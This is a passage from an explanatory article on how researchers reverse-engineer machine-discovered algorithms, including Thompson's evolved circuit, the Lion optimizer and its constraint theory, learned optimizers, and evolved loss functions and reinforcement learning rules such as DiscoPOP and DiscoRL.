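| Summed weights | Predicts with the sum of the weights from all training steps | 4.11% |

Each section also helped when inserted into simpler algorithms. The evidence that the noise helps is still weak, because the algorithm's test accuracy varied by about 0.10% between runs.

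The most valuable of these sections, the summed weights, depends on an instruction that would seem to do nothing, like an intron, to someone who checked it only during training. Predict multiplies the input by the current weights, then replaces those weights with a multiple of the sum. During training, Learn overwrites the replacement before anything uses it. Learn never runs on new data, so there the replacement stays and all later predictions use it.

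Real and colleagues found other sections worth testing by looking for code that appeared in many separate runs. When they cut training from 100 passes over the data to 10, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 runs with the longer training. This makes sense because shrinking the learning rate is a well-known way to train quickly. When they used ten kinds of object instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, compared with none of the 30 runs with two kinds. They say they don't know why.

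Some code works only by coincidence. One algorithm used the length of a vector as its learning rate, because that length happened to be a good value on the small tasks used in the search. On larger inputs the vector was longer, and accuracy could drop sharply. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with constants they could tune.

### A circuit with disconnected parts

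In the 1990s, Thompson evolved a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, which he reported in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The circuit used 100 cells of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections a computer can reconfigure. The search tested each candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulation. The circuit had no clock, and each cell responds within nanoseconds, whereas the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. After about 4,100 generations, the output was a steady 0 volts for one tone and 5 volts for the other.

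Thompson then looked for idle cells. He eliminated about half of the cells by tracing the connections back from the output. Next, a program held the outputs of randomly chosen cells constant, one at a time, and left each that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Even so, holding one of these few constant badly degraded the circuit. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

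The automatic test also failed to detect some small effects. Holding any one of certain cells in a corner constant did too little harm to register, but holding them constant together had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to check these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. A software simplifier can fail in the same way if it accepts deletions that have no significant effect on a noisy score, because many small losses can add up.

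The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but made errors outside that range. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later worked out what the disconnected cells do. These cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays of those signals in a simulation caused similar errors. They also found that the circuit responds to the length of each high pulse in the input. One group of cells begins to oscillate when the pulse ends, and the way it starts depends on how long the pulse was. The rest of the circuit turns that difference into a steady output.

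The researchers could not explain how the first group retains the length of the pulse. Its feedback loops settle within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, and the pulse then lasts thousands of times longer with no detectable activity. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They guessed that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge. They could still predict that the circuit was very unlikely to fail after long use, because every high pulse resets its loops to the same state.

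## What do machine-found optimizers do?

Searches have found two kinds of optimizer, symbolic rules and small neural networks called learned optimizers. Lion is a symbolic rule with three short formulas, which an evolutionary search found by altering AdamW. People can work through Lion's arithmetic by hand, and they have proved what problem it solves. They had to run experiments to find out what the networks do, as Thompson did with his circuit. They cannot fully explain why either kind of optimizer beats Adam on some tasks.

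### From AdamW to Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for short programs that take a weight, its gradient and the learning rate and return the change to the weight. A program can also store two extra numbers per weight between training steps, as many as AdamW stores. Each line applies one of about 45 mathematical functions. The search mutates a program by inserting a line, deleting a line or changing one of a line's inputs.

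Good programs are very rare in this space. The best of more than two million random programs was far worse than AdamW, so the researchers started the evolution from AdamW. They scored a program by using it to train a tiny network, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. Each run produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 90% duplicated earlier ones and needed no new test. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

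The networks people want to train can take more than 10,000 times as much compute as the tiny ones. In many runs, scores on the tiny networks kept rising while results on a task about 500 times larger got worse. The researchers therefore chose among the best programs by testing them on larger and larger tasks. A program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger before they tried it on one a hundred times larger. These tests are a good reason to expect Lion to work on big networks, but they do not explain how it works.

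The winning program had 21 lines. An automatic analysis removed the lines that had no effect, leaving 12, and the researchers reduced these to six by hand. The program's central step is a small change to AdamW. AdamW divides the average gradient m by the square root of the averaged squared gradient, while the evolved program divides m by the square root of m², which is the absolute value of m. The result is 1 or −1, so the program keeps only the sign of m. The search could have used a ready-made sign function for this step, but the raw program contains one in a line that had no effect.

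The automatic analysis missed another line that has no effect. It computes a hyperbolic cosine and stores it for the next step, so it appears to matter within a single step, but the next step overwrites the value before using it. The researchers also deleted a line that limits the size of the gradient and another that takes its arcsine, because the results were no worse without them. The arcsine probably did little because the arcsine of a small number is nearly equal to the number.

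The final simplification changed the rule. The evolved program updates its long-term average in two lines, with constants of 0.9 and about 1.109. Xiangning Chen and colleagues round the second constant to 1.1 and merge the two lines into one average that keeps 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of its old value at each step. Without the rounding, it would keep 0.998, so the published value of 0.99 comes partly from rounding. The average now covers about 100 steps instead of about 560, and old gradients fade more than five times as fast in the published Lion as in the program that won the search. This may do no harm, since Chen and colleagues chose an even shorter memory for language models.

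### Two averages and a sign

Lion stores one number m for each weight w. With gradient g, learning rate η and weight decay λ, a step is:

c ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The default values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Apart from the weight decay λw, every weight moves by exactly η at every step, whatever the size of its gradient.

The two coefficients let Lion average gradients over many steps and still respond quickly to a new one. Suppose m is 0.5 and a gradient of −6 arrives. Then c = 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15, so the weight moves up, even though the stored average stays positive, falling only to 0.435. In c, the newest gradient counts about 11 times as much as the one before it.

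Xiangning Chen and colleagues tested whether Lion needs two averages by replacing them with a single one and using its sign. On a mid-sized image classifier, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.5% with a coefficient of 0.9 and to 79.9% with 0.99, both below AdamW's 80.1%. The single-average version is very close to optimizers that people have designed since at least 1993, which use only the sign of the gradient, so the search's contribution was the second coefficient.

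One of Lion's advantages can be explained without theory. It uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two. One classifier needed at least 16 chips to train with AdamW but fit on eight with Lion. Lion's steps were also usually 2–15% faster, which the researchers put down to its simplicity.

### A limit on every weight

The search gave no guarantee that Lion would converge to anything useful. Lizhang Chen (not the Chen who led the search), Liu and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that every weight stays between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

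Suppose a weight is at 12, with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, so the limit is 10. The gradient pushes the weight up by 0.01 at each step. On the first step, weight decay subtracts 0.01 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.012, so the weight falls to 11.998, even though a higher value would reduce the loss. At 10 the push and the decay are equal, so the weight stops there. Its distance from 10 shrinks by 0.1% per step and halves about every 700 steps.

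Below the limit, Lion's push is stronger than weight decay. At 8, the push adds 0.01 and weight decay subtracts only 0.008, so the weight still rises by 0.002. Weight decay therefore can't keep a weight away from its best value if that value is within the limit. By contrast, if the loss is (w − 3)²/2 and λ is 0.1, gradient descent with weight decay settles at 2.73, where the gradient and weight decay cancel out. Lion can get to 3 if the learning rate shrinks enough for it to stop overshooting.

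The proof has two phases. In the first, any weight outside the limit moves towards it exponentially fast, as in the example. In the second, all the weights are inside and Lion reduces the loss. This phase is harder to prove because momentum can carry a weight past a minimum, so the loss sometimes rises. Lizhang Chen and colleagues instead found a quantity that never rises if the steps are very small:

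H = loss + k · Σ(|m| + λwm)

The sum runs over all weights, and k is a positive constant. Within the limits, λw lies between −1 and 1, so no term in the sum can be negative. H works like the total energy of a rolling ball with friction, which falls even while the ball climbs a slope. The researchers found H by starting from inequalities it would have to satisfy and working backwards, with some guesswork. Because H keeps falling, Lion approaches points where following the gradient brings no further improvement within the limits. As with most such results for neural networks, these points aren't guaranteed to be the best possible weights.

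If weight decay only sets a limit on the weights, as the theory says, raising λ should leave the final loss unchanged until the limit excludes the best weights. Lizhang Chen and colleagues tested this on the loss (x − 1.5)² + y², where the limit should start to exclude the best weights at λ = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The final loss started to rise at about 0.6. An image classifier showed a similar threshold at 0.56. An ordinary penalty on large weights would have raised the loss gradually from the start.

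This gives engineers advice they could not easily get from the code. The best λ for training speed is the largest one whose limit still includes the best weights, because a larger λ brings weights outside the limit back inside sooner. Nobody knows the best weights before training, so engineers still have to try several values.

### Lion's relatives

Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, show that weight decay imposes a limit on the weights for any optimizer whose steps, before the decay, have a maximum size. If the steps are at most b times the learning rate, the limit is b/λ. A rule that picked its signs at random, without computing a gradient, would therefore respect the same limit, and the weight at 12 would still end up at 10 or below.

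This weakens the evidence from one of the 2023 experiments. When Lion trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all the weights were within 0.1 of zero after about 200 steps. That confirms the arithmetic of weight decay, but the coin-tossing rule would have produced the same result. The threshold experiments are better evidence, because a rule that ignored the gradient would not have found the minimum inside the limit.

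The limit alone can't explain why Lion beats AdamW either. Chen, Li and Liu cite a proof that AdamW also solves a constrained problem whenever it converges. Under a steady gradient, Adam moves a weight by about η per step, just as Lion does, so a weight at 12 would also drift down to 10.

They also show that Muon, which people designed, belongs to the same family as Lion. Lion takes the sign of each number separately, whereas Muon treats the averaged gradients of a layer as one matrix. Any matrix stretches space by certain amounts along certain directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon changes every nonzero singular value to 1 and keeps the directions. Suppose the averaged gradients are

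| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |

The singular values are 4 and 2. Lion would move all four weights by the same amount, since all four numbers are positive. Muon would replace the matrix with the identity matrix, so it would move only two of the weights. With weight decay, Muon minimizes the loss under the condition that no singular value of the layer's weights exceeds 1/λ. The theory people developed to explain Lion, a machine-found optimizer, therefore also helped them understand Muon, which people designed.

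Chen, Li and Liu prove a bound on how quickly Muon converges. They define a score that is zero when, according to the gradient, no improvement is possible within the limit. After T steps, the lowest expected score so far is at most a constant times (1/√T + σ/√n), where σ measures the noise in the gradients and n is the mini-batch size. Taking four times as many steps halves the first term, but reducing the second requires larger mini-batches.

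The theory covers too broad a family of optimizers to explain which ones are good. The family includes signed momentum, gradient descent with momentum and many other methods, and the single-average versions of Lion that performed worse than AdamW have the same basic form. The theory offers some insight into Lion's second coefficient, because making β₂ larger than β₁ gives the newest gradient extra weight. In ordinary momentum, this produces Nesterov's method, which is known to speed up convergence. But the theory gives no reason to choose β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 over other pairs.

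### When does Lion beat AdamW?

Lion's advantage varies a lot between tasks. Xiangning Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers and measured these accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs:

| Network and training | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older design | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| ViT-B/16, with heavily altered images | 80.1% | 80.8% |
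| The same, with mini-batches of 32,000 | 75.4% | 77.9% |

Language models with up to 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory, but they did slightly better on average in tests of language skills. Lion and AdamW were also about equal on one text-to-image model. The researchers noticed that Lion's advantage tends to disappear when the data set is huge and of high quality.

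Lion's developers suggest that taking the sign of each update adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. The transformer results support this. Lion left the transformer with a higher training loss than AdamW, 0.75 against 0.61, but better accuracy on new images. When the developers added random noise to the trained weights, the average loss rose to only 1.37 for Lion, compared with 3.74 for AdamW. The suggestion would also explain why the table shows a smaller improvement from Lion when the training images are altered, since altering them also helps prevent overfitting. It would explain the language model results too, since a network that sees an enormous amount of text has little chance to overfit.

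This evidence is only correlational, however, because nobody in that study changed the noise while keeping the rest of Lion the same. The weight limit could also explain Lion's advantage. Lion takes larger steps than AdamW at the same learning rate, so the researchers gave it a lower learning rate and a higher λ. For the transformer with altered images, λ was 10 for Lion and 1 for AdamW. Lion's weights therefore had to stay within 0.1 of zero, while a similar calculation for AdamW gives a limit of about 1. A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by forcing AdamW's weights to stay within 0.1 as well. AdamW should then match Lion if the tighter limit is responsible, but still do worse if the noise is.

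The limit cannot have mattered much for the largest language model. Its λ was 0.01, so the limit was 100, far larger than typical weights in such a network. Training lasted about 100,000 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so even if some weight had started beyond 100, weight decay would have removed less than a tenth of the excess by the end. The theorem still holds, but people learn almost nothing about this run from it.

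Lion also worked best with larger mini-batches than AdamW did. On the transformer, the best size was 4,096 for Lion and 256 for AdamW. A plausible reason is that Lion discards the size of the gradient, so it can't take a smaller step when the sign is doubtful. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1, and the gradient from a single example varies around that value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One example then gives the right sign only 54% of the time. An average over 100 examples gives it 84% of the time, and an average over 1,000 almost always does. Lion's running average also reduces this noise, which may be why it still worked reasonably well with mini-batches of 64. The researchers think it probably has no advantage over AdamW below that size.

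Some of Lion's strength on language may come from its use of the sign operation. Kunstner and colleagues found that sign descent handles rare words about as well as Adam does, and Lion shares that property. This would help to explain why Lion beats plain gradient descent on text, but it gives Lion no advantage over AdamW. According to Ranganath, AdamW was still the dominant optimizer for large language models in 2026, which suggests that engineers haven't found a large and reliable advantage for Lion either.

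### A network that trains networks

Xiangning Chen and colleagues chose to search over programs partly because people can analyse a program more easily than a neural network and apply it to new tasks. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied optimizers of the harder kind. Theirs are recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, called the state, from one step to the next. For each weight w of the network being trained, the optimizer does two things:

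h ← F(h, g)

w ← w + r·h

Here h is the state, g is the gradient for that weight, and r is a list of fixed numbers that turns the state into a change in the weight. Each weight has its own state, but all weights share F and r. Momentum has the same form, with a single number as its state, but a person chooses its F, whereas here meta-learning sets F.

The researchers trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks. The first was linear regression, and the second was finding the lowest point of the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², which lies in a narrow curved valley. The third was training a small network to separate two crescents of points, and the fourth was training a larger network, with 82,250 weights, to recognize handwritten digits. In the outer loop, they minimized the average loss over a training run by differentiating through the entire run, which limited most runs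 to 200 steps.

On all four tasks, the learned optimizer achieved a lower average loss than momentum, Adam and RMSProp, an older method that also scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The comparison was demanding because the researchers tried 2,500 combinations of settings for each of the other methods. But averaging the loss over the whole run favors fast early progress, and in linear regression momentum kept reducing the loss late in training. Each learned optimizer was also tested only on new examples of the task it was trained on, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform on other tasks.

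### Looking inside the state

Maheswaranathan and colleagues used two methods to work out what the networks were doing. In the first, they held the network's state fixed, fed in a range of gradients and plotted the resulting change in the weight. Familiar optimizers give recognizable curves. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is set by the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which caps very large gradients, makes the line level off at both ends. Momentum moves the whole line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope.

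The second method comes from the study of dynamical systems. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged as long as the gradient stays the same. They found these with a computer by minimizing the squared difference between F(h, g) and h. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated F behaves almost like a linear function. One can then split the state into separate directions, each of which follows its own simple rule:

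v ← βv + αg + constant

Apart from the constant, this is momentum. The coefficient β determines how long a gradient's effect lasts along the direction. At β = 0.9, half of the effect is gone after about seven steps. A network with a hundred numbers in its state could in principle run a hundred kinds of momentum at once, but one or two directions accounted for most of the momentum on the first three tasks. The optimizer for handwritten digits used several.

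The strongest evidence comes from an optimizer for linear regression that performed exactly as well as momentum. Its main direction had nearly the same β and α as the best settings for momentum, which people can calculate for this task. When the researchers ran that direction without the rest of the network, it behaved almost identically to the full optimizer, so one line of algebra could replace the neural network. With more training, however, the optimizer began to outperform momentum, and the one-line formula no longer explained everything it did.

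The researchers also found a gentle form of clipping. On the Rosenbrock function, where a step out of the valley produces a huge gradient, the curve of step size against gradient levels off for large gradients. In linear regression, most gradients fall on the straight part of the curve, so the optimizer hardly clips them. In the optimizer for handwritten digits, the curve bends back, so beyond a certain point a larger gradient produces a smaller step. The same bend appeared in several optimizers that started from different random weights. The researchers don't know what purpose, if any, it serves.

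Two of the optimizers, the ones for linear regression and handwritten digits, contain a clear learning rate schedule. When the gradient is held at zero, the state still drifts towards a fixed point, in directions that r leaves out of the update, so the weight doesn't change. But the drift changes the slope of the curve, so the effective learning rate first rises and then falls. Engineers often write such schedules by hand, with a warm-up followed by a decay, but here the drift of the state sets the timing. It is not obvious why the other optimizers lack a clear schedule.

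All four optimizers also lower their learning rate after large gradients, as RMSProp and Adam do, but by a different mechanism. In the learned optimizers for the first three tasks, each gradient has its own fixed point, and these points form an S-shaped curve. Several large gradients in a row pull the state towards one end of the S, where the slope is shallower, so the steps are smaller. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the learning rate recovers. This probably accounts for part of the advantage over momentum, which has to use a learning rate low enough for the largest gradient that might occur.

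The digit optimizer also uses lower learning rates for biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, than for other weights, and higher rates in later layers than in earlier ones. Its only input is the gradient, so it has no direct information about which layer a weight belongs to. It may rely on biases having larger gradients in the later layers, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. They could test it by shrinking the gradients of the biases before the optimizer receives them. If gradient size is the cue, the optimizer should start to treat biases like other weights.

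Most of these findings rest on how closely a curve from the network resembles one from a known method. That makes familiar mechanisms easier to find than new ones. For example, researchers can see the backward-bending curve this way but can't interpret it. The researchers say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms work together. They suggest that someone might compress the mechanisms into a formula, which would bring a neural rule closer to one like Lion.

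### VeLO

Later learned optimizers are larger and more complicated. The best known is VeLO, which Metz and colleagues introduced in 2022. In VeLO, a recurrent network receives a summary of each block of weights, such as the weights of one layer, and uses it to set up a tiny second network that updates every weight in the block. Metz and colleagues trained VeLO on a wide variety of tasks for about 4,000 chip-months, roughly 40 times the chip time used in the search for Lion, ignoring differences between the chips.

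VeLO's developers intended it to work on new problems without any tuning. Rezk and colleagues tested it independently in 2023 and found that it had an important setting that needed tuning for each problem. It also didn't reduce the training loss faster than its competitors, and its final results were not consistently better.

VeLO would also be harder to analyze than the networks from 2020. The gradient is the only input to those networks, so one curve shows every update the optimizer can make to a weight in a given state. VeLO's small network has several inputs, and the larger network can change how it responds to them during training. Researchers could still plot how the update depends on one input at a time, but each plot would hold only for particular values of the other inputs and a particular moment in training.

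## What do machine-found loss functions and reinforcement learning rules do?

The loss function determines the gradients that an optimizer such as Lion uses. Searches have found several loss functions that people can explain well, mostly because the formulas resemble existing methods. In reinforcement learning, searches have also produced rules that are neural networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. Researchers have shown that certain parts of one such rule matter on small games, but they know much less about what its internal numbers represent.

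### Losses that rise near certainty

A classifier assigns a probability to each class. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. This loss falls as p rises, all the way to p = 1, so training keeps pushing p up long after the network has the right answer.

Santiago Gonzalez and Risto Miikkulainen evolved an alternative called the Baikal loss:

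−(1/n) Σ (log yᵢ − xᵢ/yᵢ)

Here n is the number of classes, yᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i, and xᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the loss becomes ½(1/p − log p − log(1 − p)), where p is the probability given to the correct class. The term −log(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the loss rises again when the network is nearly certain. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen interpret this as protection against overconfidence, which would help the network avoid fitting its training data too closely.

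Setting the formula's derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest at p = 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two classes and 0.32 for ten. With ten classes, the other nine would then have a probability of about 0.08 each. The network would still pick the right class, but its probabilities would be a poor guide to how often it is right. The formula doesn't show whether the rise in loss near certainty is what improves accuracy. Researchers could test this by comparing Baikal with another loss that is lowest at the same p.

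### From an evolved loss to a designed one

The search that found Baikal used genetic programming for the formula's structure and a second population-based search for its constants. In *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that this combination needed a supercomputer, even with shortened training runs. Their method, EvoMAL, evolves 25 formulas at a time for 50 generations, using 12 operations such as addition, logarithm and absolute value. In the first few generations, more than half of the formulas often lacked the network's prediction or the correct answer, so the search repairs such formulas by inserting both.

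EvoMAL then puts an adjustable weight on every connection in a formula's tree. The weights start close to 1, and EvoMAL tunes them by differentiating through the training of a small model. People can read the resulting formula's structure, but its constants are fitted, like the 870 in the scheduling formula.

One of the evolved losses is the absolute cross-entropy loss. Apart from an overall scale, its value for a correct class with probability p is

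|log(φp)|,

where φ is one of the fitted constants. With φ = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With φ = 1.1 the loss is zero at p = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and rises to 0.095 at p = 1.

*Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) relates this loss to label smoothing, a human-designed method. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91, almost exactly where the evolved loss is lowest.

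The two losses act alike at the start of training and at the very end, but not in between. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the correct class's score, with a positive number for an upward push:

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Evolved loss, φ = 1.1 | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
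| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

At the start of training, all ten classes have a probability of about 0.1, and label smoothing pushes every score in the same direction as the evolved loss, but nine tenths as hard. Near the end, both losses push the correct class's probability, p, back down from 1. In between, label smoothing's push weakens as p approaches 0.91, whereas the evolved loss pushes as hard as cross-entropy until p reaches 0.91 and then abruptly reverses. An example with p close to 0.91 can therefore bounce back and forth across that value.

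Raymond used this analysis to design sparse label smoothing, which has no such jump. Ordinary label smoothing adds up a term for every class. The sparse version assumes that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, so it needs only p. For ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the loss is

−0.91 log p − 0.09 log((1 − p)/9).

Its push on the correct class's score is 0.91 − p, the same as for ordinary label smoothing. Raymond reports that it runs significantly faster and uses less memory than the ordinary version.

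Few explanations of machine-found designs have led to a new method in this way. This one also gives the fitted constant a meaning, which nobody has managed for the 870. The loss stops pushing the network's confidence upwards at 1/φ, so changing φ to 1.25 should leave a well-trained network with probabilities of about 0.8 on its training examples. But the explanation is limited by how well people understand label smoothing. It doesn't explain why a target of 0.91 gives better results on new images than a target of 1.

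Raymond also examined two earlier hypotheses about why learned losses do well. One is that they lead training to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. The other is that they adjust the learning rate indirectly. Doubling a loss doubles its gradients, which in plain gradient descent has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A search could therefore raise its score just by finding a better scale, and an engineer who had already tuned the learning rate would gain nothing from such a loss. Adam mostly cancels the scale of the gradients, so an advantage that comes only from scale should nearly disappear with Adam.

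### A preference loss with a bump

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. In 2024 Chris Lu and colleagues used a language model to search for loss functions for this kind of training. The best known one they found is DiscoPOP.

Let x measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, compared with the model it started from. If the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the ratio between them has grown fourfold. Then x = β log 4, or about 0.07 with β = 0.05. A standard loss designed by people, direct preference optimization, is log(1 + e⁻ˣ). DiscoPOP blends this with a plain exponential:

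(1 − s)·log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + s·e⁻ˣ, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05))

The blending weight s goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as x passes through zero. Both ingredients fall steadily as x increases, but the exponential is higher, so switching from one to the other creates a bump:

| x | Direct preference optimization | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| −0.12 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
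| 0.07 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 0.20 | 0.598 | 0.815 |
| 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

This makes the loss non-convex, with a local minimum at about x = −0.12, where gradient descent on a single pair would get stuck. Every pair starts at x = 0, where the loss rises with x, so the gradient at the start of training pushes the model towards the answer people rejected.

The developers suggested that the non-convex region might help by acting as a kind of curriculum or by adding randomness. A simpler possibility is that the region hardly matters, because x can easily cross the bump. In an answer of 200 words, making each word 0.35% more likely is enough to double the probability of the whole answer. Since all pairs share the model's weights, a training step on some pairs can easily move x past 0.07 for others, and beyond that point the loss pushes them in the right direction. An experiment could test these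 explanations by replacing the bump with a gentle downward slope and leaving the rest of the loss unchanged. If the results stayed the same, the way the language model combined two familiar formulas would be enough to explain the bump.

### A penalty on value estimates

A reinforcement learning agent often learns a value function as well as a policy for choosing actions. The value function estimates the total reward the agent will get from its environment, such as a game, and usually gives later rewards less weight. The agent could wait until the game ends to check an estimate, but it usually learns faster by bootstrapping, which means using a later estimate to correct an earlier one.

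DQN, a widely used method that people designed, estimates the value Q of each action. Suppose an action has an estimated value of 5. The agent takes it, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where the highest estimated value is 4. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the target for the first estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The estimate exceeds the target by an error δ of 0.4, and DQN's loss is δ². Because the target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, it tends to be too high.

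In 2021 John Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved symbolic losses for such agents. One of them, DQNReg, adds a single term:

δ² + 0.1·Q

The extra term lowers value estimates, which counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate, but it lowers high and low estimates by the same amount. A little calculus shows that, for a fixed target, the loss is lowest when Q is 0.05 below the target, whether the target is 2 or 200. If all the estimates settle in this way, the result is the same as subtracting 0.05 from every reward. With a discount of 1% per step, these reductions can lower an estimate by as much as 5 in total.

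This makes some of DQNReg's behaviour predictable. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which action is best in a task that never ends, but it makes long episodes less attractive in a task that can end early. The subtracted 0.05 is negligible when rewards are in the thousands and much larger than the rewards when they are in the thousandths. These predictions are exact only if each estimate can change separately. In a neural network the estimates share weights, so the penalty on actions the agent has tried also affects the estimates for actions it hasn't.

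### Rules that language models write

A language model can write a whole training procedure rather than one formula. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) banned value bootstrapping and other standard mechanisms during the search to see whether new kinds of rule would appear. They ran the search for ten generations and scored each candidate by training agents in five environments.

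The two best rules both train a network to simulate the environment. One rule, CG-FPD, plans a few steps ahead in the simulation and trains the policy to copy the plans. The other adjusts the policy by differentiating through the simulated steps. CG-FPD scored 248 on a swimming task, compared with 95 for PPO, a standard method, but on a walking task it scored 1,604, compared with 4,595 for SAC, another standard method. Sygkounas and colleagues describe both rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms, which helps explain why people can summarize them briefly.

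Agents trained with these rules often reach a high score and then lose it. The evaluator probably contributed to this because it recorded the best score an agent reached at any time during training, so it did not penalize rules whose agents later got worse.

Sygkounas and colleagues also added a value estimate to CG-FPD's planner to test whether banning such estimates hurts its performance. The best scores fell in all three environments they tried, from 241 to 195 in a lunar landing task, for example, though results varied less between runs. They conclude that the value estimate biases the planning. But they had tuned CG-FPD's constants without the estimate and didn't retune them after adding it. Real and colleagues avoided this problem by retuning their evolved learning algorithm after each change. The experiment shows that the estimate lowers the best scores with these settings, but not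 whether it would help after retuning.

### Predictions that nobody defined

A neural rule can also learn what an agent should predict. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early rule of this kind, Learned Policy Gradient. DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) is a larger successor.

A DiscoRL agent outputs a policy and a long list of numbers (600 in one version) that people have not given any meaning. After the agent has played for a while, the rule's network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and computes targets for the policy and the numbers. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

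The rule's network starts with random weights, so the first targets are useless. The outer loop of meta-learning adjusts the rule to increase the reward that many agents earn in different environments, without specifying what a prediction should represent. If the network set each target to the current reward plus 0.99 times the next prediction, the prediction would become an ordinary value estimate. The outer loop would keep this target only if it helped agents earn more reward, and it could find a different one.

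In the 2020 work, this process produced Learned Policy Gradient, which has its own form of bootstrapping. The search used toy environments, but the rule also performed reasonably well on Atari games. The search for DiscoRL used 57 Atari games to produce Disco57, then added harder environments to produce Disco103. Disco103's network has 754,778 weights, whereas DQNReg has a single extra term. People have reduced another neural rule for reinforcement learning, Learned Policy Optimisation, to a closed formula, but they have not done this for Disco103.

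Oh and colleagues examined what Disco57's undefined predictions had come to represent. They report that the predictions identify features of upcoming events, including large rewards and the policy's future entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across its actions. It is zero when one action is certain and log 4, or about 1.39, when four actions are equally likely.

These links are correlations. The predictions come from a network that processes the same observations as the policy, so they could carry information about future rewards even if the rule didn't use it. Testing whether the rule uses that information would require changing it and measuring the effect on learning. For example, researchers could remove from the predictions whatever forecasts large rewards, leave the rest intact, and see whether the rule sets worse targets for the policy.

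### Turning the predictions off

Luo (2026) made a blunter intervention on Disco103 in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*. Luo set three parts of the loss to zero for agents playing Catch, a game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. The agents no longer trained their undefined predictions, including those that depend on the chosen action, or an auxiliary prediction of the policy. They still trained the policy itself and an ordinary value estimate.

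The effect depended on the size of the grid. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play, and each figure summarizes 18 runs:

| Grid and change during training | All losses | Without auxiliary losses |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8, no change | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 8×8, controls reversed | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| 16×16, no change | 0.990 | 0.221 |
| 16×16, controls reversed | 0.905 | 0.157 |

On the small grid, agents without the auxiliary losses did just as well in the end and recovered slightly faster after Luo reversed the controls. On the large grid, most agents without these losses failed. When the task stayed the same, only four of the 18 ever reached a score of 0.8 in the second half of training, compared with all 18 agents that had the losses.

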